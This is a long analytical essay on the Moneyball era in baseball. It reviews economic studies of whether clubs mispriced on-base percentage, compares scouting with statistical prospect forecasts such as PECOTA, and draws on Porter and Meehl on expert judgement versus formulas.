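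Billy Beane took over as general manager that October, and Alderson left for the league's head office a year later. Beane became famous for doubting scouts, who had misjudged him as a player. They had adored him as a schoolboy, and the New York Mets had used a first-round draft pick on him, but he hit .219 in 301 major-league at-bats over six seasons, according to FanSided's *Uneven impact* (2016). Alderson signed him in 1989, and within a year Beane had given up playing to become an Oakland scout.

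### Winning on a small payroll

Oakland won 74 games in Beane's first season, then 87, 91, 102 and 103. In 2002 Oakland and the New York Yankees each won 103 games, but Oakland paid its players about $44 million and the Yankees paid theirs more than $125 million. Oakland's payroll came to about $430,000 per win and the Yankees' to about $1.2 million.

Lewis followed the club through that season. Oakland had just lost three hitters, including its best, Jason Giambi, who had left for the Yankees as a free agent. The club could not afford another hitter as good. Beane and his assistant Paul DePodesta, a Harvard economics graduate, noticed that the three departed players had an average on-base percentage of .364 and looked for three cheap players whose average would match it. One was Scott Hatteberg, a catcher who could no longer throw properly because of a damaged elbow. Oakland signed him for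 less than a million dollars and taught him to play first base, where he rarely had to throw. His on-base percentage that season was .374.

DePodesta had also tried to work out how much more on-base percentage mattered than slugging. He imagined a team with an on-base percentage of 1.000, which would never make an out and so would score for ever. A team with a slugging percentage of 1.000 might hit only one home run in every four at-bats. From this and his own calculations, he concluded that a point (.001) of on-base percentage was worth three points of slugging, when most analysts would have said about one and a half.

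In *Quantifying Market Inefficiencies in the Baseball Players' Market*, Baumer and Zimbalist (2014) take two claims from Lewis's book. The first is that clubs had been valuing players by the wrong measures, so some skills, above all drawing walks, cost less than they were worth. The second is that a clever poor club could therefore keep up with rich ones. They add that if the first claim was right, the second would stop being true soon after the book was published.

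### Hudson, Mulder and Zito

Critics of the book, including David Haglund and Jonah Keri, object that Lewis passed over the players who mattered most. The pitchers Tim Hudson, Mark Mulder and Barry Zito started 99 of Oakland's 162 games in 2002, and Zito won the award for the league's best pitcher. The shortstop, Miguel Tejada, won the Most Valuable Player award with only 38 walks. Oakland had found all four by the usual means, drafting the pitchers and signing Tejada as a teenager in the Dominican Republic.

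The run totals support the critics. An average American League team scored about 780 runs that year and allowed about as many. Oakland scored 800, eighth among the league's fourteen teams, and allowed 654, the second fewest. Its hitters were some 20 runs better than average and its pitchers and fielders some 125 runs better. Oakland's ballpark helped pitchers a little, so the true gap was smaller, but after any reasonable adjustment the team still won mainly by preventing runs rather than by getting on base. James's formula for turning runs into wins gives Oakland about 97 victories, so the other six were probably luck.

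By Lewis's account, Beane insisted on Zito when his scouts preferred another college pitcher, so scouting is only part of the story of the pitchers. The pay system explains more, because all three were still in their cheap early seasons, and any club with three such pitchers would have looked thrifty.

None of this shows whether clubs were paying too little for on-base percentage. Oakland could have had excellent pitchers and also bought its hitters at a discount. We can only find out by looking at player salaries across the whole league.

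### Hakes and Sauer's test

The economists Jahn Hakes and Raymond Sauer published the first proper test in 2006, using performances from 1999 onwards and salaries up to 2004. They estimated what each skill was worth in wins and what clubs paid for it, then compared the two.

For the first step they took 150 team seasons and ran a regression, a calculation that finds the weights with which some quantities best predict another. They predicted a team's share of games won from its own on-base and slugging percentages and those of its opponents. On-base percentage for and against accounted for 82.5 per cent of the differences between teams, slugging for 78.7 per cent, and the two together for 88.5 per cent. A point gained by a team's hitters should be worth as much as a point its pitchers deny the other side, so Hakes and Sauer then made the two weights equal, which barely worsened the fit:

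Share of games won = 0.500 + 2.032 × (on-base percentage − opponents') + 0.900 × (slugging percentage − opponents')

A team that raises its on-base percentage by ten points, say from .330 to .340, can expect about 3.3 more wins over 162 games. Ten more points of slugging add about 1.5 wins. A point of on-base percentage is therefore worth about 2.3 points of slugging, which is less than DePodesta thought but still a lot.

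In the second step they predicted each hitter's salary from his on-base and slugging percentages the year before. Their calculation also allowed for how often he batted, whether he was a catcher or an infielder, and whether he was a free agent or could go to arbitration. They used the logarithm of salary, so that a weight can be read as a percentage change in pay. Audette (2020), in *A Replication and Cross-Validation*, reprints the results:

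| | On-base percentage | Slugging percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in winning | 2.032 | 0.900 |
| Weight in salary, 2000–2003 | 0.842 | 2.453 |
| Weight in salary, 2004 | 3.681 | 2.175 |

Before *Moneyball* came out in June 2003, a hitter with ten more points of on-base percentage earned only about 0.8 per cent more, other things being equal, while one with ten more points of slugging earned about 2.5 per cent more. Clubs paid about three times as much for a point of slugging as for a point of on-base percentage, although the slugging point added fewer than half as many wins. In 2004, the first season after publication, ten more points of on-base percentage raised pay by 3.7 per cent and ten more points of slugging raised it by 2.2 per cent. Hakes and Sauer concluded that Lewis had been right that clubs undervalued getting on base, and that the market had corrected itself within a year.

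The evidence for a sudden correction is weaker than it looks in the table. The 2004 figure comes from about 340 players and has a standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty, of 1.6, so the true weight could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 6.8. If the two periods are treated as separate samples, the increase from 0.842 to 3.681 is only about 1.6 times its own standard error, which many researchers would not count as a reliable difference. Clubs also paid many of the 2004 salaries under contracts signed before anyone could have read Lewis.

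### Did the correction last?

Audette rebuilt both steps from public records in an undergraduate thesis. The weights in winning were almost identical to the original ones, at 2.034 for on-base percentage and 0.902 for slugging. The salary weights matched less closely but moved in the same direction. The weight on on-base percentage rose from 1.134 before the book to 4.965 in 2004, while the weight on slugging fell from 3.089 to 2.116. On-base percentage also mattered more in the thesis's computer simulation of 21 seasons, but this adds little because every simulated team had the same mix of singles, doubles and home runs, which varies between real teams.

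Audette extended the salary calculation to later years and found that the weight on on-base percentage fell back to 1.495 in 2005–2008 and 1.110 in 2009–2012, then rose to 3.566 in 2013–2017. The two weights repeatedly switched order from year to year. Audette concluded that the 2004 reversal was one of many and that pay in a given year may depend mostly on which kinds of hitter happen to be free agents.

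That may go too far. Audette could not get reliable data on players' contract status and used age instead, which is a poor substitute because two players of the same age can be years apart in contract status. The calculation explained only about half of the variation in salaries, compared with two-thirds in the original, and the standard errors for on-base percentage were around 1. The low figures for 2005–2012 could be real or noise.

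Baumer and Zimbalist had the missing records of service time, and 8,824 player seasons from 1985 to 2012. Comparing on-base with slugging percentage is flawed because a single raises both, so they split hitting into three skills that overlap much less: *eye* (walks and times hit by a pitch, per turn at bat), *bat* (batting average) and *power* (bases per hit). For each skill, they estimated how much a 1 per cent improvement added to a player's pay and divided that by how much it added to a team's runs. If clubs paid equally for runs from every source, the three ratios would be the same.

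| | Eye | Power | Bat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1997 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 1998–2002 | 0.48 | 1.52 | 0.55 |
| 2003–2007 | 1.04 | 1.27 | 0.57 |
| 2008–2012 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

Just before *Moneyball*, clubs paid about three times as much for runs from power as for runs from walks. Ten years later, they paid only slightly more for runs from power. An average free-agent outfielder who raised his walk rate by ten points would have earned about $36,000 more in 2000 and about $125,000 more in 2010, after allowing for the general rise in salaries. The amount clubs paid for walk rate began to climb in 2002, before the book, overshot in 2004 and then fell. Baumer and Zimbalist think general managers' views changed slowly over decades, a change Lewis may have sped up.

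### Whose salaries count?

A player's salary reflects the current market only if clubs competed to sign him that year. Young players cannot move to another club, and older ones may be in the fourth year of a contract. Daniel Brown, Charles Link and Seth Rubin therefore used data from 1996 to 2011 that included contract lengths and signing dates. The economist Michael Wenz, who reviewed their work for Baseball Prospectus, reports that on-base percentage rarely predicted pay before 2003, and that from 2003 it regularly predicted the pay of free agents but not of players still under their clubs' control. Moneyball was published after the 2003 season had begun, so clubs had started to pay for walks before the book could have influenced them.

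Holmes, Simmons and Berri (2018), in *Moneyball and the baseball players' labor market*, looked only at free agents signing new contracts and came to the opposite conclusion. They found no lasting change in what clubs paid for on-base percentage. Pay for power rose, and in their view the market was efficient both before and after the book. Limiting the sample to new contracts is sensible because every salary in it is newly negotiated. But only some dozens of regular hitters sign as free agents in a typical winter, so a handful of large contracts can shift the result. This is probably partly why two careful studies of free agents disagree.

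A third group of salaries suggests that clubs learned slowly. In *A New Test of the Moneyball Hypothesis*, Farrar and Bruggink predicted runs instead of wins, because hitters don't control the runs their own pitchers allow. Ten more points of team on-base percentage added 28.5 runs a season, and ten more points of slugging added 17.4. They then took the 2006 salaries of 154 hitters with at least six years in the major leagues and found that ten points of either cost the same, about $370,000. By these figures, a club in 2006 could still have scored more runs for the same money by buying on-base percentage instead of slugging. But some of those salaries came from contracts signed before the book was published, so a club signing a new player probably had less to gain.

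### Is the comparison itself biased?

The most radical objection comes from Yashiki and Nakazono (2021), in *Moneyball Revisited*, a discussion paper from a research institute of the Japanese government. They argue that a point of on-base percentage and a point of slugging are not comparable, because slugging varies more among teams, with a standard deviation of 29 points against 15 for on-base percentage. A 20-point lead over rivals is therefore easier to gain in slugging, so slugging may still add more wins even though each point is worth less.

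Yashiki and Nakazono measured everything in standard deviations, using the seasons from 1989 to 2018. On-base percentage had a larger weight in winning than slugging when both were measured in ordinary points (1.700 against 1.083), as is usually found, but slugging had the larger weight in standard deviations (0.440 against 0.359). Slugging counted for much more than on-base percentage in salaries up to 2003, and about the same afterwards. They concluded that *Moneyball* had made clubs undervalue slugging and that payrolls may have become less efficient.

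They are right that the raw weights do not tell us which skill explains more of the gap between good and bad teams. A general manager with a budget has a different question, which is how many wins each skill brings for the money it costs. Changing the unit multiplies the wins and the cost by the same factor and leaves the bargain where it was, just as cloth does not get cheaper when the shop prices it by the foot. (Slugging varies about twice as much as on-base percentage among players as well as among teams, so the factors do cancel.)

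Their own standardised figures provide a check on this. Up to 2003, on-base percentage and slugging had almost equal weights in winning (0.419 and 0.436) but very different weights in the logarithm of salary (0.030 and 0.209). Clubs therefore paid nearly seven times as much for slugging, relative to the wins each skill brought. From 2004 the weights were 0.267 and 0.431 in winning and 0.098 and 0.137 in the logarithm of salary, so pay relative to wins differed by only about 15 per cent between the two skills. The best support for their conclusion comes from measuring salary in plain dollars, which gives more influence to the highest-paid stars and makes on-base percentage appear overpaid after 2003. With either measure, the mispricing that Lewis described existed before the book.

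The basic claim of Moneyball holds up fairly well. In these studies, a point of on-base percentage was worth roughly 1.6 to 2.3 times as much as a point of slugging, and most of the evidence suggests that clubs paid too little for it until about 2002. Pay for it then began to rise before the book came out. The apparent overnight correction in 2004 looks like a spike in a noisy series, and economists still disagree about where the price settled. Clubs may also have overpaid for slugging on purpose. As Farrar and Bruggink point out, crowds like home runs, and an owner who sells more tickets by hiring a slugger has not made a mistake, even if his team wins fewer games.

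### Why clubs changed when they did

Pete Palmer and Dick Cramer had published the essentials in 1974, so the knowledge was nearly thirty years old, but by the 1990s ignoring it cost much more. The average salary rose from about $370,000 in 1985 to $3.2 million in 2012, and a club that misjudged a free agent might pay for the mistake for years. The gap between rich and poor clubs had also widened. Oakland's new owners had cut the budget, so the club would lose if it bought the same players as everybody else, and an unusual method was less risky there than in New York.

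The second change was in who owned the clubs. John Henry, who had made a fortune trading commodities by statistical rules, led the group that bought the Boston Red Sox in 2002. That autumn Boston offered Beane the general manager's job. He accepted and then changed his mind, so the club promoted Theo Epstein, who was 28. It also hired Bill James, who joined for the 2003 season. That winter Boston cheaply acquired Bill Mueller, Kevin Millar and David Ortiz, all of whom got on base well, and in 2003 it scored 961 runs, the most in baseball. The next year it won its first World Series since 1918, with a payroll about twice Oakland's.

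Boston's success also explains why a poor club's advantage could not last. On-base percentage was in every newspaper, so rivals could easily copy a club that bought players for it. Oakland's staff also took its ideas to other clubs. J. P. Ricciardi left to run Toronto after the 2001 season, and DePodesta took over the Los Angeles Dodgers in 2004. An analyst cost less than the worst player on the roster, and by 2007 at least nine other clubs employed analysts full-time. Once a few clubs had dropped the old beliefs, the others started to lose games and money to those clubs.

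Wenz suggests that the change might have come without Oakland, because in the same years the steroid scandal may have made clubs wary of paying for sluggers and cheap computing was reaching many industries. He proposes comparing clubs that had analysts before *Moneyball* was published with clubs that did not. If the book taught people something, the clubs without analysts should have changed their spending more after 2003.

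The payroll figures do not show that richer clubs gained an advantage by copying Oakland's methods. Hakes and Sauer had thought that better measures were tying wins more closely to spending, since clubs would now get what they paid for. Baumer and Zimbalist used the league's official payrolls and found no such trend. Payroll accounted for about 30 per cent of the differences in winning in 1998–2002 and 17 per cent in 2008–2012. Oakland won between 88 and 96 games in each season from 2003 to 2006, on payrolls that had risen to about $60 million. That was still good value, but not as good as its earlier 103 wins for $44 million.

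### Distrust as an explanation

The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) and a shorter essay, "Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity" (1996), that experts adopt strict quantitative rules mainly because powerful outsiders do not trust their judgement. A trusted elite can use its discretion, but experts in a weak position have to show that anybody following the rules would have reached the same answer.

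One of Porter's cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. A 1936 law allowed its flood-control projects to go ahead only if the benefits exceeded the costs. Electricity companies and railways that stood to lose business then attacked the Corps's figures before Congress. A rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, fought the Corps for a decade over a dam on the Kings River in California, where each agency's method favoured its own project. The government responded with a uniform method and outside economists to apply it. American accountants lost a similar fight in the 1920s and 1930s, when their leaders said that a company's figures needed expert interpretation and regulators insisted on standard categories. Porter told Florin in *the greatest number* that such professionals, left to themselves, would have made adjustments and exceptions wherever those seemed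 necessary.

Alderson lacked the standing that other general managers got from a playing career, and statistics let him make arguments that did not depend on it. He let La Russa, who had won, manage as he liked, but expected Howe, who had less standing, to follow the front office. Similarly, the owners who brought in analysts often came from finance and had no particular reverence for baseball men.

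But distrust of experts does not fully explain why the clubs changed. Bill James and his readers had loudly distrusted the experts since 1977, and clubs ignored them for two decades because hobbyists could not block a club's spending as Congress could block a dam. Distrust had an effect only when an owner could dismiss people or a rival was winning. Clubs also used numbers for a different purpose. The Corps needed figures that hostile outsiders could inspect, and nobody ranked its dams by whether they had paid for themselves. A baseball club learns 162 times a year whether it has won, and it hides its best calculations because they are worth more if nobody else has them.

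Porter's experts also gave up discretion when they adopted rules, whereas Beane gained it. He took decisions away from his scouts and his field manager, traded players constantly on his own judgement, and in the 2002 draft overruled men who had spent their careers watching amateurs.

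## 2001 to 2012: what the resisters argued and how scouts fared against statistics

The scouts whom Beane overruled in 2002 had reasons to distrust amateur statistics that were unrelated to players' looks. A major-league batting record is informative because all the hitters face roughly the same pitchers. Schoolboys in Iowa and Florida face different pitchers, most of whom will never play professionally. In an essay defending scouts for Baseball Prospectus, Russell Carleton wrote that a study built on comparisons of such records would fail any course in research methods. A scout who has watched bad baseball in many places for years can use memory to compare hitters who never faced the same pitchers.

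Clubs could learn very little from the amateur record of Travis Hafner, one of the best hitters in the major leagues from 2004 to 2006. He grew up in North Dakota, where he played 20 to 25 games a summer, and then hit well at a Kansas junior college that has sent only one other hitter to the majors. Texas drafted him 923rd in 1996. Hafner told The Ringer (2019) that clubs probably mark players down for that background, and that he thought this was reasonable because good hitting against junior-college pitchers is hard to project.

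The resisters also argued that a player can succeed among amateurs with methods that will fail at higher levels. A pitcher with good control and a mediocre fastball may strike out plenty of teenagers, who are not yet good enough to hit his pitches. Nate Silver, who built the forecasting system PECOTA for Baseball Prospectus, came to accept this about pitchers. He wrote there in 2007 that two pitchers in the low minor leagues can have similar statistics and radically different methods, but a hitter can hardly hit 20 home runs at that level without real power.

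Yusmeiro Petit was his awkward example. At 20, Petit struck out 29 per cent of the batters he faced in Double-A, two levels below the majors, and walked only 4 per cent. PECOTA ranked him the 17th-best prospect in baseball in 2006, and the magazine Baseball America, which relied more on scouts, ranked him 69th. He got his strikeouts through control and deception, and over the next seven years he was worth slightly less than a replacement player. (He later became a useful relief pitcher.)

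Finally, the statistical record leaves out some of what matters about a player. PECOTA had no information on injuries, makeup or the mix of pitches a pitcher threw. In 2007 it rated Francisco Liriano the best left-handed starting pitcher aged 25 or under, although he had just had elbow surgery and would miss the whole season. The scout John Sanders told Silver that players' mental skills develop more slowly than their physical ones, so he was lenient with anyone under about 24 who showed signs of maturing.

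These arguments are strongest for high school players and get weaker as a player rises. By Double-A the opponents are decent, the seasons are long, and an analyst can adjust for the league and the ballpark. In 2006 PECOTA could not rank Justin Upton and Alex Gordon, the first two picks in the previous year's draft, because they had almost no professional record. On draft day a club had to depend on its scouts for players like them or stick to college players, as Oakland did.

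The resisters could also point to a successful club, Atlanta, which finished first in its division in every completed season from 1991 to 2005. The Hardball Times' *Baseball's Hegelian Dialectic* reviews a book by Bill Shanks that offers the club's methods as an answer to *Moneyball*. Atlanta drafted as many high-school pitchers as it could, held more tryout camps, hired more scouts and was patient. Shanks's blueprint also includes staying away from free agents, which is hard to reconcile with Atlanta's signing its best pitcher, Greg Maddux, as a free agent. Atlanta's success is no better as proof for scouting than Oakland's was for statistics, since each is only one club.

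The economist Andrew Zimbalist also objected to *Moneyball*, though he likes numbers. Scientific American's *When It Comes to the Baseball Stat Rage* reports his point that Oakland's on-base percentage fell from .360 in 2000 to .339 in 2002, the team's most celebrated year. The league's average fell by about 18 points over the same two years, so Oakland's 21-point drop is less damaging than it sounds. Zimbalist's broader complaint, that people mistake counting for science, was fair, and Craig Wright had said much the same around 1990.

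### Status and the 2012 award

Other objections were mainly about who had the right to speak. Joe Morgan, a Hall of Fame second baseman and by then a leading television commentator, attacked *Moneyball* without having read it and more than once talked as if Beane had written it. Statisticians rate Morgan among the best second basemen ever because he walked and stole bases so well. Carleton's point about uneven opponents tells a club which statistics to distrust, and the club can check whether he is right, whereas Morgan's complaint implies only that people who have not played should keep quiet.

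The two kinds of objection got mixed up in November 2012, when baseball writers voted on the American League's Most Valuable Player. Miguel Cabrera of Detroit had led the league in batting average (.330), home runs (44) and runs batted in (139), the first player to achieve this Triple Crown since 1967. Mike Trout of the Los Angeles Angels, a 20-year-old for most of the season, had batted .326 with 30 home runs and 83 runs batted in, stolen 49 bases and played superbly in centre field. The writers gave Cabrera 22 of the 28 first-place votes. The *Detroit Free Press* ran a column by Mitch Albom under a headline calling the result a defeat for "stats geeks".

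Cabrera was the better hitter that year. Palmer's formula puts him about 50 runs above average and Trout about 39, before adjusting for the Angels' ballpark, which was harder on hitters. Trout was thrown out stealing only five times, so his steals were worth roughly 7 runs. Yet the statistics websites put Trout at about ten wins above replacement and Cabrera at about seven. Most of that difference came from estimates of their fielding, the least reliable part of the calculation. A writer who distrusted one season's fielding figures could therefore reasonably have voted for Cabrera. He could also have pointed out that Cabrera batted 58 more times, because Trout spent April in the minor leagues.

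Many of Cabrera's supporters argued instead that he had won the Triple Crown and taken his team to the playoffs. But decades earlier, Lane and Rickey had described the faults of two of the Triple Crown's three statistics, batting average and runs batted in. The Angels had also won 89 games to Detroit's 88, and missed the playoffs only because they played in a stronger division. People who claimed to trust their eyes over a computer were defending one set of statistics against another, and anyone who watched the two men run and field would have seen why Trout was valuable.

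### The players Oakland took in 2002

Readers could eventually check how the draft Lewis described turned out. Oakland had seven of the first 39 picks, six as compensation for free agents it had lost. Beane and DePodesta had listed twenty players they would take if money were no object. All were from colleges, where statistics were more informative than in high schools. The club got thirteen of them.

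Six of the thirteen played in a regular-season major-league game, and three became regulars for several years. Nick Swisher hit 245 home runs, Joe Blanton won 101 games as a pitcher, and Mark Teahen played seven seasons. Three of the other first-round picks, Ben Fritz, John McCurdy and Steve Obenchain, never reached the majors. When Oakland's scouts remarked on the body of Jeremy Brown, the overweight Alabama catcher, Beane answered that the club was not selling jeans. Oakland took Brown 35th, to the scouts' dismay, and he batted eleven times in the majors before retiring at 28.

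This is about what a club could normally expect from such picks. It's also weak evidence for the method, because by Lewis's own account the scouts liked Swisher too. The two sides disagreed about players like Brown, and the scouts were right about him.

Oakland's preference for college players led it to pass over some future stars. After Swisher went 16th, other clubs took the high-school pitchers Cole Hamels (17th) and Matt Cain (25th) and the high-school hitter Joey Votto (44th), all of whom had better careers than Blanton. But these examples are chosen in hindsight, and many other high-school players from the same rounds did not succeed. A single draft with a handful of useful players cannot show which method is better.

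### Rival lists of prospects

Published rankings of minor-league players give a larger sample. In 2001 Rany Jazayerli of Baseball Prospectus graded three lists of the top 40 prospects that had come out a year earlier. Baseball Prospectus relied mainly on statistics for its list and Baseball America on scouts, while the independent analyst John Sickels used both. Jazayerli graded each player on how he had developed since, with 4 as the middle grade, and took a weighted average for each list. The top player's grade counted 40 times, the second player's 39 times, and so on down to once for the last.

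| | Baseball Prospectus | Baseball America | John Sickels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade, whole list | 3.72 | 3.69 | 3.67 |
| Pitchers among the 40 | 11 | 16 | 17 |
| Average grade, pitchers | 3.97 | 3.73 | 3.46 |
| Average grade, hitters | 3.64 | 3.66 | 3.79 |
| Average grade, players on no other list | 3.56 | 3.94 | 4.57 |

The three lists finished almost level. Jazayerli showed that changing the grades of two doubtful players would move Baseball Prospectus from first to last. He concluded that traditional scouting was no more accurate than the newer methods, and that both had done rather badly. He also averaged the three lists into one, expecting it to beat them all, but it scored 3.64, lower than each of them. The last row of the table shows that when Baseball Prospectus, his own side, backed a player the others had left out, it tended to be wrong. All five such players it ranked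 34th or lower got a 3 or worse.

Jazayerli was grading his own publication's work, as he acknowledged, but the larger problem is that he did it after one year. He gave a 3 to Alfonso Soriano, who went on to hit 412 home runs, and a 6 to the pitcher Rick Ankiel, who lost the ability to throw strikes and had to start again as an outfielder. Sickels reviewed his own lists after five years because, as he explained in Minor League Ball's *Top 50 Hitting Prospects from 2006* (2011), it takes at least that long to know. The near tie in 2001 therefore mostly shows that nobody could yet tell which list was better.

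Silver's PECOTA allowed a cleaner test because it used no scouts' opinions. For each player, the program searched for past players of similar age, build and record, and forecast his career from theirs. It also adjusted for leagues and ballparks better than anybody could in his head. Brandon Wood, a shortstop, had an outstanding season in the California League in 2005, and Baseball America ranked him the third-best prospect in the country. Baseball Prospectus explained that PECOTA ranked him 11th because teams in that league scored 25 per cent more runs than teams in the Florida State League, at the same level, and because his earlier seasons had been ordinary. Even 11th was too high, since Wood never hit well in the majors.

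In 2006 Silver published PECOTA's top hundred prospects in Baseball Prospectus, next to Baseball America's rankings. Forty-nine players were on both lists. He also picked a "Team PECOTA", the ten highest-ranked players in PECOTA's top 50 who were missing from Baseball America's, and a "Team BA" chosen the opposite way. A later review in Baseball Prospectus added up the wins above replacement of the Team PECOTA players over their first years in the majors, up to seven for each. Ian Kinsler was worth 26.5 wins, Dustin Pedroia 19.5, Adam Jones 18.5 and Corey Hart 15.0. The other six were worth 0.1 wins combined.

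Pedroia was PECOTA's greatest success. He was short, and scouts doubted he would hit for power. Baseball America ranked him 77th in 2006 and left him off its top 100 in 2007. When he struggled to bat .200 early that season, even Silver said he was hedging. Pedroia finished the season as the league's Rookie of the Year and was its Most Valuable Player in 2008. But PECOTA had rated Alexi Casilla, a similar player with more speed, just as highly, and he was worth 0.2 wins in seven years.

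Team BA had six pitchers and Team PECOTA had one. Team BA's included Jon Lester, Jonathan Papelbon and Aníbal Sánchez, who all had long careers. Scouts had radar gun readings of how hard a pitcher threw, which PECOTA did not take as an input. Silver had expected pitchers to be PECOTA's strength because so many of the young pitchers Baseball America praised in the 1990s had broken down. In Baseball Prospectus' *Lies Damned Lies PECOTA Takes on Prospects Introduction* (2007), he conceded that lists drawing on scouts had done a little better in 2006, particularly with pitchers.

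The gap was still there after six seasons. Silver (2012), in *The Signal and the Noise*, counted the major-league wins that each hundred had produced through 2011 and got 546 for PECOTA's players and 630 for Baseball America's, about 15 per cent more. Half the names were the same, so all 84 extra wins came from the other half, and a few players like Lester could account for most of them. The comparison also covered only one year's lists. But Silver had created PECOTA, which makes a result against it easier to believe.

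Baseball America's 2006 list beat PECOTA's, but this does not show that scouts beat statistics. The magazine's editors could use both statistics and scouting reports, while PECOTA had only statistics. Silver thought the editors had improved partly by paying more attention to statistics. He reasoned that the better-informed list should win unless its makers' biases were bad enough to cancel the advantage, which may have been true in the 1990s but was not by 2006.

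Silver then tried combining the two. For his 2007 list he multiplied each player's PECOTA rank by his rank on the list of Kevin Goldstein, a colleague who relied on scouting, and took the square root. He gave a rank of 150 to anyone Goldstein had left out. Pedroia, ranked sixth by PECOTA and unranked by Goldstein, scored 30, which put him 25th on the combined list. Silver thought this might be the best list on the Internet. It was too early to tell, and Jazayerli's combined list had disappointed him, but an overrated player can reach the top of such a list only if both methods rank him too high.

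According to Paine, in *The Imperfect Pursuit of a Perfect Baseball Forecast*, statistical systems, experts and crowds predict whole teams' wins about equally well. Luck limits how accurate any of them can be. If a team had an even chance in each of 162 games, its wins would typically differ from 81 by the square root of 162 × ½ × ½, or about 6.4, and no forecaster can keep their typical error below that for long.

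### What the Reds' scouts wrote

Published lists are edited, but in 2019 a former employee of the Cincinnati Reds gave The Ringer the club's own database of more than 73,000 scouting reports from 1991 to 2003. Some scouts were habitually generous and others harsh, so the same grade meant different things from different scouts. Most scouts avoided risk and gave grades near the middle of the scale, which made it hard to rank players. The overall grades also gave too much weight to skills that mattered little at a player's position.

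The individual reports include some famous mistakes. In June 2000 a scout called Albert Pujols, who became the best hitter of the decade, "lazy out of box" and thought he didn't work hard enough. Another said that 18-year-old Eric Chávez, a future star third baseman, lacked hustle. Roy Oswalt, later one of the best pitchers in the league, was expected to get no further than Double-A. In ten of the eleven reports on Hafner, scouts advised the club not to acquire him. They described his faults accurately, but he kept correcting them, and none of the scouts praised his patience at the plate.

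Those reports on Hafner undercut the argument about weak opponents. In 1999 one scout had predicted that better pitching would catch up with him above Double-A. By 2002 he had hit very well at every level of the minor leagues, including Triple-A, the last before the majors. He was no longer an unknown from a junior college, and a club that took his statistics seriously would have wanted him.

Scouts could be just as stubborn in a player's favour. The pitcher Jeff Schmidt threw 96 miles an hour but walked more men than he struck out in Double-A. The Reds' scouts kept recommending him, and he pitched only eight innings in the majors. Scouts wrote more than once that the catcher Ben Davis had "Gods body", and none of eighteen reports advised against him, but he batted .237 in his career. In the 1990s scouts described Davis as a leader and a competitor. After he failed to hit, their notes on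 his character became much harsher, and one scout called him a "Dog". Scouts claimed special knowledge of a player's character, or makeup, but here they seem to have inferred it from his batting.

Mistakes like these make better stories than correct reports do. The Ringer listed 25 players who were worth at least 20 wins in their careers and whom at least one Reds scout had told the club not to acquire. Scouts filed 249 reports on these players, and 75 gave that advice. Without Hafner and the catcher David Ross, the count was 58 of 230, or about a quarter. Most of the reports therefore did not advise against acquiring the player, even though The Ringer had chosen only players whom at least one scout had been wrong about.

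### How clubs corrected the grades

A club can adjust for a scout's grading habits if it keeps all his grades in a computer. Suppose a cautious scout's grades average 48 with a standard deviation of 3, and a bold scout's average 45 with a standard deviation of 6. A grade of 54 is two standard deviations above the cautious scout's average but only one and a half above the bold scout's. If the club converts both grades to a common scale with an average of 46 and a standard deviation of 5, the cautious scout's 54 becomes 56 and the bold scout's becomes 53.5.

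Sig Mejdal, who ran analysis for St Louis and Houston, called this straightforward in another Ringer article (2019). The scout's original grade stays in the report, and the club adjusts it when using the report in a forecast. It wasn't straightforward in the early 2000s. Keith Law, who worked for Toronto then, said the club had very little in usable electronic form. The Reds were still copying handwritten reports into their files when the scout Hank Sargent arrived in 1997.

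The conversion can go wrong when a scout with a poor territory really does see worse players, because his grades should not then be raised. It helps if both scouts have seen some of the same players. Carleton also warned that grades only rank players. The step from 40 to 50 may not be the same size as the step from 50 to 60, so averages of grades can mislead. Clubs send a second scout, called a cross-checker, to look at any player they seriously want. If the two agree, the club knows that they are using the scale alike, though both may be wrong.

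Overall grades were easier to fix. Toronto used to average a player's grades in the five skills, although its general manager didn't care whether a player could run. A catcher hardly needs to run, but a running grade of 30 would lower the overall grade of a catcher who averaged 55 in the other four skills to 50. Sargent had learned a system at Montreal that set out which skills mattered at each position, and he brought it to the Reds despite some resistance from older scouts.

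Sargent's grades matched how players turned out unusually well, and he used more of the scale than his colleagues. Before the 1998 draft, six Reds scouts graded Adam Dunn, who went on to hit 462 home runs. Sargent gave him 60.7, and the other five averaged 52.2. Some clubs also changed the questions they asked scouts. Law got Toronto to add a grade for plate discipline, on the theory that scouts would not look for it unless the form had a space for it. Other clubs asked for the odds that a player would exceed his forecast, so that a fully developed player graded 40 no longer looked the same as a raw player graded 40 who had a small chance of stardom.

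### Meehl on combining information

Psychologists had been studying this kind of problem for half a century. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts with simple formulas at forecasting, for example, which students would do well or which prisoners would break parole. In nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the experts. William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies in 2000 and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly more accurate in between a third and a half of the studies, experts were clearly more accurate in 6 to 16 per cent, and the rest were close.

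Meehl was comparing ways of combining information, not claiming that experts have none to offer. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer separated collecting information from combining it, and found that forecasts did best when a formula did the combining and the information included experts' own ratings. People are good at noticing things but, unlike a formula, weigh them differently from one day to the next. The clubs that adjusted their scouts' grades and put them into a forecast were doing what Sawyer recommended. Mejdal, a committed advocate of statistics, said that scouts still "add tremendous predictive ability" after a club has got all it can from the numbers.

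Silver's result fits Meehl's finding, which is about experts and formulas working from much the same facts. Baseball America's editors combined their information by judgement, which Meehl's studies suggest is the worse way, but they still beat a formula because it had no measure of how hard a pitcher threw.

Meehl allowed for one exception. A formula might predict that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but if you learn that he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula. Liriano's elbow injury was this kind of exception, and Silver marked him down for it. But experts can see such exceptions where there are none. A scout who overrides the statistics whenever a player strikes him as lazy, as one did with Pujols, will lose more from the false alarms than he gains from the real exceptions. A doctor can confirm an injury, but there is usually no way to confirm a bad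 attitude glimpsed over a game or two.

### When to trust a scout's eye

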